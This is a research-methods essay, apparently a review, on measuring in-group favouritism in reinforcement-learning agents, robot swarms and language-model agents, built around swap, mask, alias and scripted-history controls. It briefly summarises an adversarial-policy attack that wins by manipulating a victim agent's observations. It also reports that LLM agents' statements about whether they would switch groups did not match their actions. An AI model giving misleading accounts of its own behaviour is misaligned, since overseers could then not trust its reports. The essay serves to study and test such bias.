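Suppose both counts have a standard deviation of 4. With 100 unrelated pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.57. If matching creates a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.25. Without matching, this would take five times as many episodes. Buffalo and colleagues point out that ordinary seeds don't bias the average. They only make it unsafe to conclude from an individual pair of episodes that the marker caused a particular knock-out.

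As a simple check, the experimenter can run a "placebo" swap, in which the repainting code replaces red with the same red. If the two episodes differ, the code has disturbed the random numbers. Buffalo and colleagues warn that identical episodes don't prove that the matching will hold under a real change.

### Changing one agent's view or everyone's

A game can display different colours to each agent, as Perolat and colleagues' orchard game does. An experimenter can therefore change a co-player's colour for the focal agent alone or for every agent, and the two changes may produce different results.

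In an invented example, five red agents play with one blue co-player. One red agent, the focal agent, knocks out the co-player four times per episode. This falls to one when the co-player looks red to the focal agent only, and to two when it looks red to everybody. In the second case, the other four red agents leave the co-player alone, so it spends more time near the apples and gives the focal agent more opportunities to fire. Repainting the co-player for everybody would therefore show a reduction of two knock-outs, which underestimates the focal agent's response to colour, a reduction of three.

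The swap can also make an agent seem to respond to colour when it doesn't. If red agents tend to join attacks that others have started, repainting the co-player for everyone removes both the colour and the attacks. The focal agent might then stop firing even if it ignores colour. Köster and colleagues found a similar indirect effect when they placed evenly trained agents among biased ones.

Repainting the co-player in every agent's view, including its own, is still the right test of how much better an outsider would do if it could pass as a member. But the co-player's view of itself may need to stay unchanged. A blue agent that suddenly sees itself as red might approach red agents more often, and its own behaviour would then affect the result.

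Over a long episode, repainting for one agent can produce scenes that may never have happened in training. For example, the focal agent may see red agents repeatedly attack what looks like another red agent. This problem affects the single-moment comparison less, so it is useful to report both that and the full-episode comparison.

### Crossing origin with marker

Outsiders usually differ from insiders in both colour and training. To separate their effects, the experimenter tests the focal agent with co-players from its own training run (familiar) and from another run (strangers), showing each with the focal group's marker and with the other group's. The figures in the four invented cases below are knock-outs per 1,000 steps.

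| Co-player | Mainly colour | Mainly origin | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, own marker | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Familiar, other marker | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Stranger, own marker | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Stranger, other marker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Marker effect | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Origin effect | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The marker effect is the average increase when a co-player changes from the focal group's marker to the other one. The origin effect is the average increase when a stranger replaces a familiar co-player with the same marker. In the first case, the marker effect is [(9 − 2) + (10 − 3)] / 2 = 7 and the origin effect is [(3 − 2) + (10 − 9)] / 2 = 1, so these agents respond mainly to colour. In the second case the effects are reversed, so the agents must be responding to something about strangers other than their colour.

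An experimenter who compared only ordinary insiders with ordinary outsiders would get 2 and 10 in all four cases. The average effects of marker and origin don't distinguish the last two cases either, because both effects are 4 in each. In one of these cases the agents attack mainly when colour and origin both indicate an outsider, while in the other either is enough. Experimenters should therefore report the four separate figures along with the two averages.

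Raw counts understate the differences because each knock-out in the orchard removes the co-player for 25 steps. A co-player knocked out ten times is present for only 750 of the 1,000 steps, which gives a rate of 13.3 knock-outs per 1,000 steps present. One knocked out twice is present for 950 steps, which gives a rate of 2.1. Adjusting all four figures in the first case this way raises the marker effect from 7 to about 9.8 and the origin effect from 1 to about 1.4, assuming that nobody else shoots the co-player.

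The experiment works only if marker and origin vary independently. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) shuffled the labels in groups of nine language-model agents, with four from one model family, three from another and two from a third. They gave every agent a false label while keeping the number of each label fixed. This forced all the members of one family to share a label, so label and family partly coincided. Giving each marker to half of the co-players of each origin avoids this overlap.

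A large origin effect may arise because the focal agent recognises its training partners by their behaviour, or because it reacts badly to any behaviour it hasn't seen before. To tell these apart, the experimenter can replace one in ten of a training partner's moves with a random move. If the focal agent now fires at this partner as much as at a stranger, unfamiliar behaviour may be enough to explain the effect. The experimenter can also train the two groups together some of the time, as Köster and colleagues did, so that the other group's habits are familiar too. If the focal agents still treat the other group worse when everyone has the same marker, unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation. As in the earlier tests, differences in skill or in how often the co-players shoot first could also explain the effect.

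### When a missing marker confuses the agent

Marker ablation tests whether agents use a marker such as colour by hiding it instead of changing it, for example by painting every agent grey. But grey may never have appeared on an agent during training, so the network's response to it could be unpredictable.

Suppose red agents knock out red co-players twice per 1,000 steps, blue ones 10 times and grey ones 14 times. If they also knock out yellow co-players 13 times, and neither grey nor yellow appeared in training, the agents are probably attacking grey co-players more because the colour is unfamiliar, not because group membership is hidden. A low figure for grey would be just as hard to interpret, since the agents may have failed to recognise the grey shape as a player.

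Trained agents can be sensitive to small changes in a game. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced tools for changing single elements of Atari games and described how agents learn shortcuts, which are superficial patterns in training that stop working in new situations. By the time of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of them make the game simpler, so a person should do at least as well as before, and a fall in an agent's score is unlikely to be due to added difficulty. A similar control for ablation would be to paint something irrelevant grey, such as a wall, and check whether the agents pick fewer apples.

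Masking with a familiar value reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) tested this with simulated humanoids, including in a game where one tries to run past another. It hid the opponent's position from the agent under test by fixing the observed position at a typical starting value. An ordinary opponent then won 78% of games, compared with 47% when the agent could see it. Against an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses, the agent lost 86% of games without the mask but won 99% with it. The exploiting opponent was evidently winning through what it made the agent see, not by physically blocking it.

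The same mask made the agent worse in one setting and much better in another, even though the game did not involve group membership. A change in performance after masking shows that the agent used the hidden information, but not how. The fixed value was also familiar to the agent only from the start of a game, because a real opponent would then have moved.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always make an agent play worse. In the same study, opponents that acted at random or did nothing won less than 1% of games of sumo and of the running game, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. An experimenter therefore has to check the effect of unfamiliar inputs in each game. One check, used in the study, is to record the network's activity during games with a normal opponent and fit a statistical model of what activity is usual. Activity looked highly unusual when the agent met the exploiting opponent, and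 almost as unusual with a random one. In sumo between humanoids, however, normal opponents that hadn't supplied the original recordings looked as unusual as the random one. The method can indicate that grey markers put the network in an unfamiliar state, but it can't show that the agent is confused.

Replacing a feature with an average may be safer than adding noise. *CFPO* (2026) removes selected visual features while training models to reason about images. Models scored 55.30% when the training replaced these features with the image's average and 55.01% when it added noise. The paper attributes the difference to noise creating inputs unfamiliar to the model. The difference is small, however, and averaging can also create unfamiliar inputs. For example, the midpoint between the red and blue used by Köster and colleagues is a purple that their default agents had never seen.

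If one of the markers is new to the agents, even a swap can't show whether they are attracted to the familiar marker or avoiding the new one. In the running example, every agent in run A was red, so those agents had never seen blue before the test. The experiments with simulated fish in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023) have the same problem, because the fish had never seen the alternative to the familiar colour. Either attraction or avoidance would put outsiders at a disadvantage, but avoidance of new colours would also affect a training partner painted green. The experimenter can run that test, or make sure that both colours appear in training.

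### Choosing an intervention

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What the result can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Shows a co-player with another group's marker | Whether this agent responds to the marker | Both markers must be familiar |
| Randomise | Gives each co-player a random marker in every episode | The marker's average effect in live play | Other agents may react too |
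| Mask | Hides the marker or fixes it at one value | Whether this agent uses the marker at all | The masked view may be unfamiliar |
| Retrain | Trains new agents without markers | Whether favouritism develops without them | New agents may learn to use other cues |

A swap is usually the best way to test an existing agent. Randomising markers is useful when there are too many co-players to swap one at a time. If colour and origin are unrelated across episodes, the experimenter can compare how agents treat all the red co-players with how they treat all the blue ones. Each co-player's marker should stay the same throughout an episode, because an agent with memory may never have seen a co-player change colour.

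Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues randomised individual identity by giving each agent a new badge in every episode. This prevents agents from becoming familiar with one another over the long term, but preserves their colours.

Masking is easier to interpret if the fixed value is a real marker. If the agent has met both all-red and all-blue groups, the experimenter can run the same episodes once with every co-player shown as red and once with every co-player shown as blue. An agent that behaves the same way in both probably isn't using the colours. Running only the all-red version would hide the difference between groups, but it would also make every co-player look like a member of a red agent's own group.

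Retraining agents without markers can show whether the game and training method produce favouritism when colours are absent, but not why the original agents behaved as they did. It also takes several training runs, because one new run might differ by chance. Köster and colleagues weakened the markers gradually instead of removing them, using similar shades of purple. The distance between the two groups' colours, measured by red, green and blue values, fell by a third at the first step and by another third at the second. They trained new agents with each pair of colours, so no agent faced an unfamiliar marker in the test. This makes it easier to attribute the reduction in bias to the weaker distinction between the groups.

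### Recognition without markers

In the second column of the earlier table, the marker effect is only 1. An experimenter who ran only the swap might report that the agents are nearly impartial, although they knock out strangers almost four times as often as training partners. A small marker effect shows that the agents make little use of that marker, but they may be using something else to tell strangers from partners.

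Starting position is an easy cue to overlook. If training partners always enter from the west and strangers from the east, an agent can attack outsiders without looking at their colour. Timing can also reveal which run a co-player came from, for example if agents from run A always leave a patch after taking five apples. Agents from other runs may turn or approach a patch differently. The handshakes that Knight and colleagues observed are another cue.

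To find out whether such cues exist, the experimenter can train a separate program to guess each co-player's origin from its position and movements, but not its colour. If the program guesses well, the focal agent could do the same, though it may not. The experimenter can then remove the cues one at a time by randomising starting positions, adding short pauses, or having a training partner replay a stranger's recorded path. If the program fails, the cues may still exist, because the agent's network may be better at detecting them.

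Averages can also produce a misleading null result when agents use different markers. The 784 people in *Increased complexity of social category markers leads to diverse rule-based categorizations* played a video game in which they could zap others out of their way. They zapped players who looked different from them more often than players who looked similar, but the gap was smaller when appearance combined shape and colour or varied along a gradient. Individual players still used simple two-way rules, but the more complex markers made these rules more diverse. If artificial agents did the same, one might respond only to shape and another only to colour, so a colour swap averaged over both would understate the bias. The experimenter should swap each feature separately and report the results for each agent.

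Groups can form without any markers to swap. In *The Emergence of "Us and Them" in 80 Lines of Code*, simulated agents with no shared identity formed groups that cooperated internally and defected against outsiders. Reciprocity and transitivity (roughly, treating a friend's friends as friends) were enough to produce these groups. Caticha and colleagues' simulated societies also split into camps when no agent had a bias about labels, so swapping labels there would have no effect.

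*First Steps Toward a Swarm Robotics Model of Self-Domestication and Language Evolution*, by Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, shows one way this can happen step by step. The researchers simulated 50 robots that collected items and brought them back to one of two nests, with 25 robots assigned to each. The robots couldn't tell which nest the others belonged to, but they could recognise one another individually.

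When robots met, they could play a naming game. One robot sent a word to the other, and the game succeeded if the other already knew it. Both then forgot all their other words. If the game failed, the listener added the new word to its list. Each robot also remembered how its games with every other robot had gone, and used this to update the probability *s* that it would agree to play with that robot again:

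*s*(new) = *k* × (games won / games played) + (1 − *k*) × *s*(old).

Here *k* is the number of games the pair has played divided by 10, capped at 1. If *s* is 0.5 and a pair has won four of its five games, the new value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If it has won only one of the five, the new value is 0.35. After ten games, the value depends only on the pair's record. A robot that refuses to play "attacks" the speaker, which sends it back to its nest.

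Robots from the same nest met more often, so they tended to agree on a word and become more willing to play with each other. When the two nests settled on different words, games between them usually failed. Robots from different nests then increasingly rejected each other, and because a rejected meeting doesn't update the record, this slowed any recovery. Cambier and colleagues ran nine combinations of nest distance and initial willingness, 100 times each. When both groups shared a nest, each group took about as long to agree on a word as the whole swarm did, which is what we would expect if the division depends on who meets whom.

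This is still recognition of individuals, not group favouritism, because a robot has no record of a new nest-mate or a new outsider and would treat them alike at first. But the nest-mate would probably know the right word and win its games, while the outsider would lose them. A shared word could then serve as a behavioural cue to group membership. The difference in treatment would appear only after several meetings, so a test that ended after the first would miss it.

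In the later version of their model, Miletitch and Raviv varied the size and decay of the robots' memory, the size of the group, the robots' initial sociability and the spread of resources. The in-group bias emerged across these conditions, which gives testers good reason to look beyond colours and labels. With robots like these, a tester can do the equivalent of a marker swap by exchanging the codes that identify individuals, so that an outsider's message arrives under the code of a trusted nest-mate. If the receiving robot agrees to play, it is relying on its record for that code. The tester can then change the word in the message to see how long the trust lasts.

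## Testing language-model agents with group labels and histories

A language-model agent's identity marker is usually just a word in its prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. A line such as "Your group: Blue" assigns the agent to a group, and tags beside the other agents' names show theirs. An experimenter can swap or delete these words in seconds, but finding the source of any favouritism is harder.

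Agents in the orchard acquire favouritism through training, which changes their networks. A language model can acquire it from pretraining, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of human writing, much of it about loyal friends and hostile strangers. It can also acquire it from its prompt, which often includes a log of what has happened so far. Changing the log can change how the model acts even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Experimenters can therefore give one model many different histories without retraining it.

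There is some evidence for the first source. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are", and found patterns of in-group solidarity and out-group hostility similar to those in people. A 2023 preprint of the study, with the same title, also found significant bias in four large collections of web text commonly used for pretraining. Models with extra training in following instructions showed less hostility to outsiders but not significantly less solidarity with insiders. Testing whether models act on these associations, for example by treating a co-player badly, requires a different kind of experiment from sentence completion.

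### Separating the label from the history

Yujiao Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, an October 2026 preprint, separates the effect of group labels from the effect of history. Chen ran about 4,400 small societies of agents on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models.

Each core society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, which Chen reshuffled for every society. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The agents involved in an allocation each get a log entry showing who gave what to whom and everyone's group. By the end, an agent has about thirty entries.

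Each agent then makes a series of decisions, much like probe trials. Each decision is a separate call to the model, with no memory of the others. The agent divides points between an insider and an outsider, and favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's. The conditions come in pairs that differ in one respect, as in this invented example.

| Decision | History in the prompt | Labels shown | Favouritism (points) |
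|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | 0 |
| Label only | No | Yes | 2 |
| Label and history | Yes | Yes | 6 |

The label effect, which Chen calls the cue effect, is favouritism with the label only minus favouritism at baseline, or 2 − 0 = 2. The history effect is favouritism with both label and history minus favouritism with the label only, or 6 − 2 = 4. Because the labels are visible in both of these conditions, the history effect includes anything the history adds to the label's meaning, such as evidence that Blues help other Blues.

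### When giving costs something

Chen ran the decisions in two versions. In one, the agent has to give away all ten points, and the prompt states that it receives nothing either way. In the other, the agent has a stake because it can keep as many points as it likes.

This small change reversed which effect was larger for gpt-4.1-mini, one of the smaller and older models. Its label effect fell from 6.23 points (95% confidence interval 5.27 to 7.19) to 1.84 (1.41 to 2.27). Its history effect rose from 0.42, with an interval that included zero, to 3.77 (2.95 to 4.59). The table shows this model and six others.

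| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, stake | History effect, costless | History effect, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
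| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the costless version, and in all twelve the effect shrank by about 2 to 7 points when giving had a cost. Thirteen of the fifteen had a positive history effect when giving had a cost. Chen argues that earlier experiments of this kind greatly overstated the effect of a label alone, because every published one that Chen could find used a costless allocation.

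Chen changed the prompt for gpt-4.1-mini one phrase at a time to see which words were responsible. In the original version, where the model had nothing to lose, more than half of the replies gave all ten points to one candidate. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing reduced this to 25%, and adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero. Chen's explanation is that the model tends to act out its group membership when it can split points between two groups without giving anything up. Experimenters who want to know how an agent will behave when its choices matter should therefore test it on choices where it has something to lose.

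Part of the fall in favouritism, however, came from having fewer points to divide. When gpt-4.1-mini could keep points, it kept about four. Dividing the remaining six in the same proportions as before would have reduced its favouritism from 6.2 to about 3.7 points without making it any fairer. Chen measured about 2.6 in this test, so the model also became more even-handed, but by less than the full drop from 6.2 to 2.6.

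The same problem affects the history effect in the opposite direction. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average, depending on the model. With a history, they kept 2.8 or fewer on every model except gpt-4.1-nano and GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an agent with no history gives 3 points to the insider and 1 to the outsider, and after ten friendly rounds gives 7.5 and 2.5. The difference has risen from 2 points to 5, but the insider's share is still three-quarters. Reporting that share alongside the difference in points would show whether a history makes agents more partial or only more generous.

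Chen attributes the small history effects in the costless version to a ceiling. If the label alone already leads a model to send nearly everything to insiders, history has nothing to add. This explanation fits gpt-5.6-terra, whose two effects sum to exactly 10, but it fits gpt-4.1-mini less well, because its effects sum to only 6.65.

### Giving familiar partners new names

Favouritism often persisted when Chen hid the labels but kept the history. The agents still had names, such as A7, and the log recorded which group each name belonged to. To test whether agents were using the names, Chen ran an alias control, which showed them the same two candidates under new random names but left the old names in the log.

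With the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The drop was 5.9 points for gpt-4.1 and the full 10 points for gpt-5.6-luna. With the labels visible, new names made almost no difference on eleven models and changed the result by at most 1.4 points on the others. Chen concludes that the favouritism that remained with the labels hidden came from recognising individuals, and that bias towards a group as such appears only when a label is present.

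The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second is slightly overstated. An agent that recognises A7 may favour it because A7 was generous, or because it remembers that A7 is a Blue. New names remove both reasons, but another of Chen's tests helps to separate them. With labels hidden and names unchanged, gpt-4.1-mini gave 4.3 points more to an insider who had always been stingy towards it than to an outsider who had always been generous. This looks as if the agent was favouring a group it remembered, although it may also have been repeating its own earlier gifts. Most of the larger models favoured the generous outsider.

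The alias control is still worth including whenever agents have names and a memory, because labels deleted from the final prompt remain in the log.

### Bias that counts of actions miss

Chen contrasts the alias result with Lee's (2026) *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, citing it for the idea that "standard audits miss" bias without visible labels. But in the May 2026 version of the paper, Lee found almost no bias in any of the six models when labels were hidden. The bias Lee thinks audits miss occurs when labels are visible, because it lies in who receives each action.

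In Lee's simulation, twenty agents belong to two groups called Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent meets another at random and can compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip or criticise. The simulation scores how much each agent trusts every other from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. A compliment raises trust by 0.15 in both directions, cooperation raises it by 0.20, and criticism lowers it by 0.15. The scores appear in the agents' prompts. Lee measures bias as an agent's average trust in members of its own group minus its average trust in members of the other group. Each condition was run twenty times on each of six fairly small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

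Qwen3-8B favoured its own group most strongly. With labels visible, its rate of compliments was 14.6 percentage points higher towards insiders than outsiders, its rate of cooperation was 15.8 points higher, and its rate of neutral responses was 30.1 points lower. By the end, its agents' trust in insiders exceeded their trust in outsiders by 0.100, compared with −0.003 when labels were hidden. The gap for the other models ended between 0.014 and 0.046. Lee also recorded a Qwen3 agent from the Kappa group meeting a Tilon and then another Kappa in consecutive turns. The agent's trust in both was 0.50, but it gave the Tilon a neutral greeting and the Kappa a compliment. This difference could be chance, since the model's replies are partly random, but it illustrates the pattern in the averages.

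Llama-3.1-8B shows how an audit could overlook favouritism towards insiders. When labels became visible, the overall share of each type of action changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and about 85% of the model's actions were compliments. Yet it complimented insiders in roughly 91% of meetings and outsiders in 79%, a gap of 11.9 points. An audit can detect this gap by counting actions separately for each type of recipient.

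In Lee's hidden-label condition, the agents had no information about anyone else's group, even in their memories, so they had almost nothing to discriminate by. Their lack of bias is therefore weak evidence for Lee's conclusion that group membership matters only when it is visible. This condition corresponds to Chen's baseline, whereas Chen's agents made their hidden-label decisions after ten rounds with visible labels, so the two results are compatible. Experimenters who report that labels were hidden also need to say whether the agents' history contained them.

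Lee's trust scores also depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so in 500 turns each pair meets about 2.6 times. Qwen3 agents added 0.054 more trust per meeting with an insider than with an outsider, which should produce a gap of about 0.14. The actual gap was 0.100, probably in part because trust can't rise above 1. Lee expects longer runs to widen the gap, since it was still growing at the end. However, the models rarely lowered trust, so in a long enough run nearly every pair would approach the ceiling and the gap should shrink. The difference in actions per meeting is a better measure of how the agents treat one another.

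That difference doesn't separate the effect of the label from that of the history either. By the middle of a run, an agent may compliment an insider because of the label or because it already trusts that insider more. Lee did find that the trust gap didn't require repeating the labels throughout the prompt. When the prompt showed only the agent's own group and its current partner's group, 34% to 80% of the gap remained, depending on the model.

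A further condition limited each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns. The trust gap was smaller with this limit for all six models. This isn't quite a test of whether agents will give something up to help others, because compliments remained unlimited and agents couldn't keep anything for themselves. The simulation also turned any offer over the limit into a neutral response, which would reduce the gap by itself.

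### Writing the history by hand

Live histories have a drawback as evidence because the agents create them. A model inclined to favour its group will fill the log with favouritism and then read it. To avoid this, Chen replaced the ten live rounds with scripted ones. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group favoured itself, but the insider on offer had been stingy to the agent and the outsider on offer had been generous. The table gives favouritism in points, with a stake and with labels hidden in the final decision.

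| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

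Favouritism became negative in every model when the agent's own group had favoured the other side. A history that only made agents more generous couldn't have produced this result, which therefore resolves the earlier worry about points and shares, at least for these scripts. Chen also argues that the result rules out models reproducing the findings of famous psychology experiments from their training data, since those experiments found that people favour their own group.

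Chen describes the agents as conforming to the behaviour they have observed, with no fixed attachment to their group. Even if this is the cause, an agent that gives an insider six points more because insiders have always received more is still favouring its own group.

Live play can make a model look impartial even if it would favour its own group after a different history. In the live societies, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. After a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Chen explains that Astra opened every live game with an even split, so its agents saw only even splits and kept making them. Astra favoured its own group by 0.2 points when Chen showed it only its own allocations from the scripted history, and by 5.0 points when Chen showed it only other agents' allocations.

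A model that behaves fairly among copies of itself may behave unfairly when other agents supply the history. Testing trained agents only with their training partners leaves the same gap in coverage. A better test would use at least three kinds of history: one that the agents generate, one in which groups favour themselves, and one in which the agent's group favours the other. The third shows whether the agent copies whatever it sees or has a preference of its own. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, copied generosity towards the other group (−3.23) much more than favouritism (0.83). A test with only polarised histories would have missed how strongly its behaviour depended on the history.

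In live play, two rounds of history affected gpt-5.6-terra almost as much as ten (7.4 points versus 7.75). Several other models were still changing after ten rounds, so experimenters should vary the length of the log before concluding that it doesn't affect a model.

### From individuals to the group

Chen also tested whether favouritism extended to members the agent had never dealt with. The test added two newcomers, one with each label, who appeared in the log only in a line announcing their arrival. After live rounds with a stake, history increased gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism towards the new insider by 3.49 points, almost as much as for familiar partners. The effect extended to newcomers in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models.

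The language-model agents seemed to blame a group only when the group as a whole behaved badly, unlike the agents in Montrey and Shultz's model, which blamed every outsider for what one of them did. When one member of their group cheated, agents on 14 of 15 models cut that member's points to about zero, but their favouritism towards uninvolved insiders changed by less than a point on 14 models. When two insiders robbed an agent for five rounds and the rest of the group went along with it, agents on 12 models also gave much less to uninvolved insiders.

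Chen also moved agents from one group to another and offered them two strangers, one with their old label and one with their new one. The agents favoured the stranger with the new label on 14 of 15 models. This is in effect a marker swap on the agent under test instead of its co-player, and it is easy to add to any test in which agents know their own group.

The agents' statements were a poor guide to their actions, so asking a model whether it favours its group is no substitute for giving it a choice that requires a sacrifice. In one experiment, a rival group persecuted the agent's group while a neutral third group stood by. No agents on gpt-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said they would switch groups, but all of them switched when Chen let them give up three of their ten points to do so.

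### Sensitivity to wording

Language models can be given the same task in many wordings, unlike the orchard networks, which receive the same kind of image in every episode. Chen repeated both versions of the allocation task with four wordings, including one in plain prose, one compressed and one that replaced "group" with "team". In the costless version, label effects varied by 3 to 5 points between wordings. The change to "team" alone raised gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra to the maximum of 10.

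With a stake, the label effect stayed small on every model and wording, but the history effect was less stable. It varied by 2 points or less across wordings on only seven of the fifteen models. The plain-prose wording reduced it from 3.77 to −0.10 on gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on gpt-4o. On the nine stronger models that showed favouritism after live play, it stayed above 2 points under every wording. Chen makes the strongest claims only for those nine.

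The reported confidence intervals don't include variation from prompt wording. The interval of 2.95 to 4.59 for gpt-4.1-mini's history effect covers only variation between societies with the same prompt, and rewording the prompt moved the effect far outside that range. Experimenters should test several wordings and report how much the results differ, much as they would with training seeds. The history effect for gpt-4.1-mini also shrank in larger societies, from 5.95 points with two agents in each group to 3.49 with nine, which Chen attributes to the difficulty of working out the groups from so many names.

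### Trusting agents of the same kind

Agents can also favour their group by believing its members too readily. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this with 12 open-weight models and nine question sets in which every question had one right answer. Before answering, the model saw seven peers all give the same wrong answer. With no mention of groups, it switched from the answer it gave alone to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. The next table shows what happened when the peers had group labels.

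| The model's group and the other group | Wrong majority from its own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green (arbitrary) | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Its own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Two of these figures, the 16.4% for a model's own family and the 11.8% for humans, don't differ significantly from 13.3%. The arbitrary colours had the largest effect overall, mostly because models discounted the other colour. They also provide the best evidence of group bias, since swapping the colours gave nearly identical results.

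The other two comparisons are harder to interpret because the experiments never swapped the groups' roles. GPT was always the outside family, so the models may have discounted GPT in particular rather than outsiders in general. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to test a GPT model too, with other families as its outsiders. Similarly, a model that follows AI assistants more than humans on logic problems may be using the label as evidence of skill at logic. That would be statistical discrimination, which might be reasonable in this setting.

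When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct peer from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of group, while a correct peer from its own group left it almost unchanged at 16.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects. Conformity fell to 8.1% with a majority from the model's own group and 5.6% with one from the other group, and neither differed significantly from the new baseline of 6.7%. A test may therefore overstate an agent's bias if it demands quick answers from an agent that normally reasons first, or miss the bias if it allows reasoning that the agent doesn't normally do. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) examines a related conflict between facts and loyalty in agents that play assigned characters.

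### Humans as the other group

When AI agents work alongside people, the most important group boundary may be the one between the agents and the people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether agents treat people as outsiders. They divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent allocate points to two recipients by choosing one of 13 options. The options ranged from favouring the first recipient at the second's expense to the reverse, so an impartial agent should choose options near the middle.

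The three sets of options differed in how many points the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. This helps to show how much the agent will take from outsiders to favour insiders. If the outsider loses two points for each one the insider gains, favouring the insider reduces the total, so an agent that only maximised total points would avoid it.

Agents favoured their own group in all three sets when the other group also consisted of agents. When Wang and colleagues told them that the other group was entirely human, choices moved back towards the middle and the differences were no longer statistically significant, though that alone doesn't prove equal treatment. Soffer and colleagues similarly found that models discounted wrong answers from every kind of outsider except humans.

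Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating people well, which suppresses a bias that is otherwise always present. They argue that this protection is fragile because it depends on the agent believing that the other party is human. In Chen's experiment, the agents gave up nothing when they allocated points, and a bare label has its largest effect in this kind of task. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether agents would still favour one another over people, or treat people equally, if being fair meant giving up points. Adding an option to keep points would be a simple way to find out.

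### Models from different developers

Soffer and colleagues scripted the peers' answers, so a peer labelled "GPT" was not a GPT model. Their results therefore show how models react to a developer's name, but not how they treat another developer's agents. An experimenter could test that by putting real models from two developers into a text version of the orchard, where each agent decides every round how many apples to take and whether to send anyone to time-out.

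The experimenter should vary the displayed developer name independently of the actual model, as with colour and origin in the orchard. Del Giudice and colleagues did this only in part when they shuffled the labels. An agent that responds to the name may have learned that association in pretraining, before it met any co-players.

Writing style is a cue that the orchard's original agents didn't have. The experimenter can remove it by limiting messages to a fixed list of phrases or by having a third model rewrite every message. The experimenter should use each developer's model as the agent under test to fill a complete cross-play matrix, with separate matrices for agents that start with an empty log and agents that start with a scripted one.

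## Checking that a test would find favouritism if it were there

If a test finds no favouritism, the agents may be impartial, or the test may be too weak to detect their favouritism. An experimenter can check the test by running it on control agents. It should detect favouritism in a positive control, an agent known to favour its own group, and find none in a negative control, an agent known to be impartial, apart from the occasional false alarm.

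### Planting favouritism at several strengths

The simplest positive control is a script. In a probe with a red and a blue partner, the script chooses the partner of its own colour with probability *s* and otherwise chooses at random, so it chooses its own colour in 0.5 + *s*/2 of trials. For the full orchard, the experimenter can add a script to an impartial trained policy. The agent moves and picks fruit as usual, but when a co-player of the other colour comes into range, the script makes it fire with probability *s*, whatever the policy would have done.

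With 50 trials, the 95% margin of error around a share of 0.5 is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.14. An exact test at the 5% level finds a bias if the agent picks either colour at least 33 times out of 50. The table shows how often this test detects the scripted agent's bias.

| Planted strength *s* | Expected share for own colour | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 8% |
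| 0.2 | 0.60 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 99% |

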